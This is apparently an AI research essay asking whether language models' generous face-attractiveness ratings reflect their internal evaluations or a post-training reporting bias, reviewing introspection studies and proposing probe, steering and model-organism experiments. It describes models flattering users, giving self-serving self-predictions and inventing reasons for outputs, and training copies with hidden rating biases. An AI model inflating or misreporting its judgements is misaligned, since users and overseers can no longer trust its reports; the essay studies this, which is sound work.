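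A model may have no single evaluation underneath its personas, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one in how models evaluate tasks. A model's internal states contain enough information for several evaluations, since probes can decode different people's tastes in art from the same states. In that case, "the model's own evaluation" is best understood as the one made by the default assistant, a persona that post-training largely created.

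### Injecting a thought

Models readily describe their own reactions to beauty. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the beauty of 347 photographs on a 9-point scale. The models' ratings were about 1.3 points higher than people's across the whole range, so generous ratings are not limited to faces.

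The researchers also asked about emotions and bodily sensations. Both people and models reported joy and admiration for beautiful pictures, and disgust and disappointment for ugly ones. People also associated beauty with sensations in the upper abdomen. Many of the models' answers instead associated it with less sensation in the hands and feet. The models have no bodies, so these answers can't be accurate reports of sensations. Their answers about joy may likewise come from what people write about beautiful pictures.

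A researcher can check a model's report about an internal state only by knowing what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore put a known state into the model, a method he calls *concept injection*. For the concept "bread", he recorded the model's internal state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words to get a "bread" vector. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, added the vector to its internal states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

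Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, and neither did the other commercial Claude models. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result. Models without post-training correctly detected injections no more often than they falsely reported them, which suggests that post-training can improve this ability as well as distort reports.

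Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so it would change if the state did.
- **Internality.** The influence runs inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

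A face rating could meet some of these requirements. If steering along a direction for attractiveness raises a rating from 5 to 6, the rating is grounded in that direction. If the model answers with a single digit, the influence must also be internal, because the model has no earlier output to read. Accuracy is harder to judge because an internal value has no unit, but a researcher can check whether faces with higher internal values get higher ratings.

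This example doesn't meet the last requirement. Lindsey points out that a state can make a model say "love" by making that word more likely, without the model representing anything about its own thoughts. A state that makes "6" more likely could work the same way. His question about injected thoughts makes this explanation less likely, because the model has to say yes before it names the concept, and the concept alone wouldn't make it say yes. But he acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

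### Seen or thought?

Lindsey's experiments used text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extended concept injection to six open vision-language models. The models had to name the main object in a picture, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought.

Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues could steer preferences, did best. When shown a plain grey picture, it named the injected concept as a thought, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the injected concept about 3% of the time, so asking about injected thoughts made it more likely to name the concept. None of the other models for which this comparison was possible named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts.

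When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. A face rating always involves a visible object, so the 3% result is more relevant here.

Gemma's reports also depended on where the researchers injected the concept. When they injected a visual version of it at the picture's positions, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 62% of trials and never reported a thought. A model might likewise report an evaluation that arises at those positions as a fact about the face ("this is an attractive face") instead of about itself ("I respond positively to this face"). This is a guess, because the injected concepts were all concrete things such as pizzas and laptops.

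The model sometimes had information that it did not report. Gemma reported no injections when it had to answer the yes-or-no question before naming the object. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then added, late in the network, a direction that makes a yes more likely. With this change, Gemma named the right concept in 39% of trials, although the added direction contained no information about which concept had been injected. With a different prompt wording, the same direction mostly produced more yes answers without the right concept.

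### What does a numeric self-report measure?

A model's rating of its own state is the best comparison for a face rating, because both come in degrees, whereas an injected concept such as "laptop" is either present or not. Martorell and Bianchi studied such ratings in *Don't Ask*, using eight open language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models rated how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were.

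For each state, the researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's internal states when it was told to act, say, happy and when it was told to act sad. The models then held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, recorded its expected value, and removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

Over the ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probe readings for the same states fell. The probe predicted the rating better when the researchers applied it after asking the question. Among the cases with a clear positive association, the probe explained 2% of the variation in ratings when applied to the model's reply before the question, and 14% when applied just before the model gave its rating.

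Asking the question moved the probe's score by about 3 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and asking about the length of the previous reply moved it by about as much. The rating therefore mostly reflected a state produced by being asked.

Steering showed that the ratings depend on these states. It moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But the ratings weren't specific to individual states. A rating was more closely associated with the probe for its own state than with any other probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of its own happiness was related to its rating of the user's happiness nearly as strongly as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person. Larger models' ratings did not follow the state before the question more closely,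 and were not more specific to it.

Pictures are useful here because, if the question comes afterwards, the model computes the states at the picture's positions before it processes the question. A face rating that reports an evaluation should vary with those states, and not just with the state at the answer position. The rating should also vary more closely with attractiveness than with youth, friendliness or the quality of the photograph. Otherwise, the model may be reporting a vague positive impression that it would give in answer to almost any question about the face.

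Examples in a prompt can also change a self-report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered emotion-like states in three open models and added example reports that belonged to a different source. The examples shifted the models' reports towards the answers for that source, although the alteration stayed the same. Stating which mechanism the question was about reduced this shift. Similarly, sample ratings of 6 and 7 in a prompt might raise a model's next rating without changing how it evaluates the face.

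A model's self-reports may be consistent and still have little to do with its choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models gave systematic ratings of how they would feel about gaining or losing money, but that these ratings were not fully tied to the models' choices. The study suggests that models may have inherited a positive skew from human language, since people's words are not a neutral record of their experience. Such a skew could also produce generous ratings before post-training.

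### The input-only control

A model can seem to report its internal state when it is only responding to its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this objection to two kinds of experiment.

One kind of test works like biofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own heart rate. The researcher computes a label for each sentence from the model's internal state, shows the model several labeled sentences, and asks it to label a new one. In one study, the sentences described good and bad deeds, and the labels came from a direction in the internal state fitted to separate the two. A model could therefore get the labels right by noticing which deeds were bad, without access to its internal state.

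Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, so the new labels still came from the model's internal states but no longer related to morality. Accuracy dropped close to the level of always giving the more common label. For labels from the main directions of variation in the states, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did about as well as the model.

In another study of this kind, models read false evidence, such as a text implying that Rome is the capital of France. Each case had one of three labels, depending on how strongly the model's internal states favoured the true answer. Gemma-3-27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the initial vectors for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

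The same control is a serious problem for face ratings. If a researcher labeled faces "high" or "low" from a model's internal direction for attractiveness, and the model learned to label new faces correctly, it could be judging how attractive the faces are, as any outsider could. The probes on an image-only network suggest that much of the information in a rating is available from the picture alone. To show access to an internal state, the model would have to report something about it that an outsider couldn't work out from the photograph.

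Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. Singh and colleagues object that the model may detect something odd without distinguishing whether it is in its internal state or the input. They added a condition that left the model's internal states unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported this as an injected thought. When it could choose whether the text, its internal state or neither had been manipulated, it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

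Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an internal oddity can itself be introspective if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three small open models where it was. The models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. When the injected vectors were random but the same size, the models did worse than chance, so they were responding to more than the size of the disturbance.

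Zou and colleagues also found that different parts of the network affect whether the model reports a change and which position it names. Suppressing the parts that control whether it reports a change could stop it from reporting one, even though information about the position was still present.

Success at this task may still be a modest achievement. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with nine sentences to compare a language model's answers with those of a linear probe at different stages of pre-training. Early on, the probe found the altered sentence 98% of the time while the model was still guessing. By the end of pre-training, the model was right 90% of the time. But even in a network with random weights, a probe found the sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. An injection leaves an obvious trace, so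 a model that can report it may still be unable to report subtler things, such as how highly it values a face.

### Privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection requires *privileged access*. On their definition, a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then correctly say that she has a fever, and her statement depends on her actual temperature, but she hasn't learned this by introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

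They tested this with the temperature setting. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or a kind of video-game monster, then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that were given the same sentence.

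This standard is hard to meet with a face rating, because one model's ratings can be used to predict another's. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ranked the London faces in similar orders. If Claude states that it finds a face fairly attractive, an outsider who shows the same photograph to Gemini can say nearly the same thing about Claude with similar effort. Evidence of privileged access could come only from cases where Claude differs from the other models, such as a face that it values more highly than they do. Claude would have to report that difference more reliably than an outsider could predict it.

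An outsider who can examine a model's internal states can also use less computation by applying a probe halfway through the network instead of letting the model finish its answer, although the outsider first has to fit the probe.

Other experiments have found privileged access after special training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained on the same task, even more capable ones. Singh and colleagues think this shows only that a model is already suited to working with its own internal vectors, while another model has to learn to interpret them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

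*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned preferences by making decisions and could then report them faithfully, without any training in self-report. In the models that reported faithfully, the preferences were represented in the same parts of the network that appeared to produce the reports. The preferences were simple linear rules, and all the models came from one family, so it isn't clear whether the result extends to something as complicated as taste in faces.

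### A rating can depend on an evaluation without describing it

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states. When it labels a film review as positive, for example, it uses an internal representation of the review's sentiment, but we wouldn't normally call this introspection. Introspection in their stronger sense requires a second process that is about the first, as when a person answers a question and separately judges how sure they are of the answer.

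A face rating can work like the label on the film review. If a model turns its internal value $r$ into a rating $y = g(r)$, the rating depends on $r$, and steering $r$ changes $y$. The rating can therefore express the model's evaluation even if the model has no representation of the fact that it has an internal value, or of what $g$ does to that value.

Failing a test of introspection is therefore not evidence that a model's ratings are empty or biased. A user who wants to know how attractive a face is needs only a good $r$ and a $g$ that doesn't distort it. A model could also pass such a test by accurately reporting an evaluation that few people share.

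Introspection matters when the user asks a follow-up question such as "Is that your honest rating, or did you round it up to be nice?" To answer by introspection, the model would have to compare $r$ with $y$, which the computation that produced the rating doesn't do. Without that comparison, its answer is only a guess, perhaps based on what people write about chatbots.

Lindsey found some evidence that models can check an answer against an earlier state. He forced Claude models to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually said it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into their internal states from before the reply, they more often said they had meant it. But some then made up a reason for having thought of bread. A model asked to defend an appearance rating of 5 might also make up a reason.

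Its answer might also be biased in its own favour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models, asked the same question about themselves and about a generic AI agent, predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves. The predictions about the generic agent matched the models' own behaviour at least as well. A model that denies inflating its ratings could be giving the more flattering answer. Nobody seems to have checked such a denial against the model's internal states.

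## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers could compare the same model before and after post-training, since asking it whether it rounded a rating up reveals little. If post-training only made the answers kinder, ratings should rise while the internal states for each face stay much the same. Nobody seems to have done this with faces, but most of the methods Laubrock used to study how models judge the authorship of German texts would also work with pictures.

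### The model and the faces

Gemma 3 is a reasonable choice because Google released versions from before and after post-training (the *earlier* and *later* models). But Laubrock found that the earlier Gemma models, when asked whether a statement was true, gave only 18% to 32% of their probability to the words "True" and "False". Laubrock also found that post-training changed Gemma's internal states for the texts more than it changed those of three other models. For both reasons, it would be useful to check the results on a second model family.

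Everyone in the London Set agreed to let researchers use their photographs, but the set is small, about two-thirds of the faces are White, and the models may have seen the photographs in training. A better set would contain 800 unpublished portraits, 100 for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, with similar ages and identical lighting. For Black faces, the confidence interval in the study by Grandas and colleagues extended almost 0.3 points either side of the estimate. With 200 faces per ethnic group, it would extend about 0.1 points either side.

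Two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.35, so each face needs many raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 40 people's ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{40(0.35)}{1 + 39(0.35)} \approx 0.96$$

The researchers should keep the individual ratings and have people rate some faces twice, to separate differences in taste between people from inconsistency within one person's ratings. For each face, another 40 people should predict how people in general would rate it, because the models will answer that question too.

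The experiment would train probes on 600 of the portraits and test them on the other 200, with nobody appearing in both groups. The London Set could serve as a second test, because a probe that works on one kind of data may fail on another. Laubrock found that in Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained to recognise AI-written newspaper articles mistook AI-written chat messages for human-written ones and vice versa.

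### Moving a probe from the earlier model to the later one

The picture should come before the question, so that the model's internal states for the picture are the same for every question. Researchers would train a probe to predict people's average ratings from those states in the earlier model, then apply it to the later model without refitting.

Similar experiments on text have had mixed results. Laubrock's probes transferred well at the positions of the text but much worse at the position where the answer begins. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a direction separating true from false statements worked in both the earlier and later versions of a model, but a direction for refusing requests, taken from the earlier version, worked poorly in the later one. A direction for attractiveness could transfer well or poorly, since it concerns what is in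 the picture but also a subject that models sometimes refuse to discuss.

The test has to preserve the average level of the probe's output. Laubrock rescaled each model's states by their own average and spread before applying a probe. That works for testing how faces are ranked, but it would hide a change that raised the model's internal attractiveness value for every face. Using the average from before post-training for both versions avoids this. If the probe then gives a face 3.0 before post-training and 4.0 after, the internal value has risen by one point on the same scale.

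Such a rise could also come from a general drift in the model's states. Using probes for age or brightness, or applying the attractiveness probe to pictures of chairs, would help detect this drift.

A more direct test is to record the earlier model's states at the picture positions, insert them into the later model at the same layer, and collect the later model's ratings. If the ratings stay high, the increase comes mainly from how the later model processes the face after that layer.

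In two models that Laubrock tested on authorship, swapping the text's states halfway through the network changed almost nothing, while swapping the states that follow the text transferred the whole effect of post-training. But when the task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved the answers partly by changing the representation of the statement. In one model, swapping only the statement's states transferred up to 82% of the improvement.

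### Ratings, choices and number habits

Both models would rate every face from 1 to 7, and the researchers would record the probability of each digit. The models would also choose the more attractive face from pairs shown in both orders, because a general tendency to give high ratings would not affect which face they chose.

The earlier model may not understand the task, which was the obstacle in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. One remedy is to train a copy of that model to rate other things, such as how brightly lit a face is or how far it is turned. This should teach it to use a scale without teaching it to rate looks. The remedy may only partly work, because a model that Laubrock trained on an unrelated judgement didn't fully learn the answer words for the question of interest.

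Post-training can also make models overuse certain numbers. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four pairs of models, each with a version from before post-training and one from after, rate the quality of translations from 0 to 9 in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. The ratings varied widely before post-training but clustered around 8 afterwards, even when human scores had a very different distribution. A habit like this could raise ratings of faces even if kindness had no effect on them.

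Reversing the scale would separate the two. Let $m$ be a model's average rating on the normal scale, and $m'$ its average when 1 means "much more attractive than average" and 7 means "much less". If the model intends an average level $L$ but habitually adds $b$ to the digit, then

$$m = L + b, \qquad m' = 8 - L + b$$

and so

$$L = \frac{m + 8 - m'}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{m + m' - 8}{2}$$

If the scale were reversed so that lower digits meant more attractive, a model that rates generously would switch to low digits, while a model with a habit of answering 5 would keep answering 5. This test assumes that the model understands the reversal and has the same habit on both scales.

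### Reference faces and whose photo it is

Researchers could test whether a model has a low standard for "average" by showing it 16 reference faces with their mean human ratings before each new face. A model that had only misjudged the standard should then give lower ratings, while one trained to avoid low ratings should still rate generously.

Examples have had mixed results in other tasks. In Laubrock's study, 16 labelled texts improved most models' answers, but the later models remained worse than the earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that examples made a small Qwen model's judgements of image quality agree less with people's. A model might also just copy the numbers it is given. Repeating the test with every reference rating raised by one point would show how much it copies.

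Next, the same photograph would be labelled either "This is a photo of me" or "This is a photo of someone I don't know". If the label comes after the picture, a difference in the ratings can't come from the states at the picture's positions. A third label, "This is someone I can't stand", would help distinguish pleasing the user from being kind to whoever is in the photograph.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's stated opinion influences an answer to a factual question. A few attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) early in the network bring the opinion to the last position of the prompt. Disabling them substantially reduced sycophancy but left factual accuracy largely intact. Researchers could look for heads that do the same with the word "me" in a request for an appearance rating.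 The effect may be larger with pictures than with text, since *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that models were more sycophantic about an image than about a written description of it.

Researchers should also ask the models for both their own view and the average person's. For the second question, they could adapt Rao and colleagues' prompt for GPT-5.5, which ruled out a "personal judgment" and asked about the score "that dataset raters would assign". The women in Leder and colleagues' study overestimated other people's ratings. If a model gives lower ratings when asked what other people would say, its own high ratings probably aren't mistaken predictions of other people's.

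### Steering by a measured dose

Researchers would steer both models by adding the direction from low-rated to high-rated faces at the image token positions. They would vary the amount added, measured in standard deviations of the faces' representations along that direction, and plot the expected rating against that amount.

If a model reports faithfully, its rating should rise steadily with the dose, and post-training should barely change the curve. If post-training taught the model to avoid low ratings, the post-trained model's curve should be higher and flatten out at negative doses. A flat stretch near the top would be harder to interpret. Gilg and colleagues found that lowering the value of one task strongly affected a model's choices but raising it had little effect, perhaps because the model already valued most tasks highly.

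Any large enough change to a model's states may alter its answers, so the test needs other directions for comparison. Laubrock used 50 random directions along which the states vary a lot and 50 differences between randomly chosen halves of the texts. If the direction for attractiveness were no different from these 100, the probability that it would have the largest effect would be 1/101. The changes also have to be small enough for the model to write coherently.

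### A model with a known bias

If these tests found no reporting bias, it might be because they can't detect one. Researchers should therefore also run them on models they have trained to inflate ratings.

Researchers could train several copies of the earlier model on the same ordinary conversations, adding 2,000 face ratings for each copy. One copy would learn people's average ratings, others would learn those ratings plus 0.5 or 1 point, and another would learn random ratings. The copy trained on people's average ratings would show what practice at rating does by itself. Whoever analyses the results should not know which copy is which.

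Laubrock's training study suggests that this is feasible. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to 20,000 conversations made a model almost perfect at judging new articles from the same sources, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. Probes at the positions of the text worked about as well as before, so the training had mostly changed the model's answers. But the training also pushed its judgements of chat messages below chance ($d'$ of −0.58), because the signs of AI writing were different there. A trained bonus of one point might likewise be larger or smaller for new kinds of photographs, so researchers would have to measure it on the test faces.

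How researchers train the bias also matters. To test methods for finding unwanted behaviour, researchers train it into models called *model organisms*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that whether these methods succeed depends on how the behaviour was trained, even when it is equally strong. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave models demographic biases in medical reasoning and found that training on preferences between answers kept them closer to the original model than training by imitation did. The inflated copies should therefore include some trained by each method.

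Researchers should also check that the tests can detect a change in representation. They can create one without training by adding a fixed amount of the attractiveness direction to the model's representation of every face. If the tests indicate a reporting bias instead, their results on the real later model cannot be trusted.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Faithful report | Trained reporting bias | Read-out loss | Different representation |
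|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe on the later model | Same order and level | Same order and level | Same order and level | Poor match with people on new faces, or a change of level after post-training |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | Close to people's in both models | Rise after post-training | Follow people less well than the probe does | High or unusually ordered, even if the model reports them accurately |
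| Choices between two faces | Match people's | Match people's better than the ratings do | May be better or worse than ratings | Differ from people's in the same way as ratings |
| Reference faces | Little change | Ratings stay partly inflated | Order improves little | Level falls if only the standard was different |
| User's photo or a stranger's | No difference | User's photo rated higher, if the bias depends on the user | No difference | No difference |
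| Own view or the average person's | Differ as they do for people | Own view is kinder | No clear prediction | Own view may be further from people's |
| Steering | Steady rise, similar in both models | Later curve higher, flatter at low doses | Weak or uneven rise | Depends on whether the direction matches the model's own standards |
| Earlier picture states in the later model | Little change | Ratings stay high | Little change | Ratings fall if post-training changed the states |

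No single row of the table is enough to tell the explanations apart. A model trained to be equally kind about everyone would pass the test with the user's photo. The entries for the explanation that the representation differs also depend on when the difference arose. If it arose in pre-training, both models have it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### A worked example

Suppose people give the 200 test faces an average rating of 3.0. The table shows invented results for the later model and for an earlier model that has practised using a rating scale, but not to rate looks.

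| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Average digit on the reversed scale | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Average rating with reference faces | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Average output of the earlier model's probe | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Probe's correlation with human ratings | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Ratings' correlation with human ratings | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Rating when the photo is the user's | 3.6 | 4.9 |
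| Prediction of the average person's rating | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Rating after steering by −2 / +2 units | 2.9 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 5.2 |

The later model's ratings are 1.6 points too high by human standards, but the earlier model's were already 0.6 too high. Reference faces lower both averages by 0.5, so about half a point seems to come from a different idea of "average". For the later model, the reversed scale gives

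$$L = \frac{4.6 + 8 - 3.8}{2} = 4.4, \qquad b = \frac{4.6 + 3.8 - 8}{2} = 0.2$$

The same calculation gives a number habit of 0.1 for the earlier model. A stronger habit therefore accounts for 0.1 of the total increase of 1.0 from post-training.

The probe's output rises by only 0.2. If inserting the earlier model's picture states lowers the later model's average from 4.6 to 4.5, the change in how the model represents the faces accounts for another 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Little of that 0.8 can be read-out loss, because the ratings match people's ranking of the faces almost as well as the probe's output does.

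A remainder of 0.8 suggests kindness but doesn't prove it, and the other results support the same explanation. The later model rates the user's photo 0.3 higher and predicts that other people would give a lower rating than its own. Steering downwards lowers its rating by only 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the earlier model. Suppose also that the tests find a reporting bias of 0.9 in the copy trained to add one point, and close to zero in the copy trained on accurate ratings.

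These results would mean that trained reporting bias explains about half of the 1.6 points and most of the rest comes from a different standard already present before post-training. If inserting the earlier picture states had instead lowered the average from 4.6 to 3.8, most of the change would be in the representation. The later model's generous ratings would then mostly be accurate reports of a more favorable internal evaluation.

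### What could go wrong

Shuffled ratings and a random network can help detect a probe that has only learned people's taste from its training ratings. A stronger check uses an outside predictor that has no access to the model. For example, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* describes an image-only network that was trained on two public collections of faces and correctly classified 81% of new faces from one collection as attractive or not.

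An experiment could test whether the model's ratings follow the probe on faces where the probe and the outside predictor disagree. Laubrock ran a similar test on the model trained on news. Its answers about individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news, and at 0.63 after accounting for a classifier that used only the words. So the answers seemed to depend on something in the model's representation beyond the choice of words. This is a stricter use of the idea behind the input-only control that Singh and colleagues applied to introspection.

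Steering might make positive words more likely without changing how the model evaluates the face. On the reversed scale, an effect on attractiveness should lower the digit, whereas a push towards high digits would raise it. Researchers could also steer one of two faces up and the other down, as in the test of the preference vector, and ask the model which is more attractive. A general push towards positive words shouldn't favour either face. If the model also starts to call the steered face older or better lit, the direction isn't specific to attractiveness.

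Another experiment could compare steering towards attractiveness with steering towards praise of the user, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates from agreement. If both raise the ratings in the same way, the supposed attractiveness direction may just be a direction for saying nice things.

Post-training may also change both representation and report, and the two changes may interact, so researchers should swap picture states between the earlier and later models in both directions. If the earlier model's states lower the later model's rating by 0.1, but the later model's states raise the earlier model's rating by 0.4, then representation contributes between 0.1 and 0.4, and a single figure would be misleading.

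Combining layers from two models can itself impair judgement. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of one post-trained model to the upper layers of its earlier version, the combined model judged authorship less accurately than either original. Testing the combined models on a judgement that post-training barely changes, perhaps a face's age, would show whether the swaps cause general damage. This test could still mislead, because judgements close to chance may be easier to disrupt than accurate ones.

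### What outsiders can test in closed models

Outsiders have no access to a commercial model's internal states or earlier versions, but they can ask it repeatedly for ratings and choices, reverse the scale, add reference faces and change whose photo it is. They could also apply a beauty filter to the photo to test whether looks affect the model's answers to other questions.

The open models with a known bias would make these results easier to interpret. If a commercial model resembled the inflated copies rather than the copy with an altered representation in every test of its answers, a trained reporting bias would become more likely, though not certain.

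Researchers would need to run all the conditions in the same period, because companies can update a model without changing its name. For example, the GPT model that Grandas and colleagues used had "latest" in its identifier. Researchers would also need to treat refusals as results. Claude's ten refusals in that study all involved the same three faces. Leaving out such faces could bias the average if the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise give a low rating.

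The companies could run the full study because they have the earlier versions of their models and access to the internal states. They could also compare a model's answers before and after any outside filter, which is impossible through a public service.
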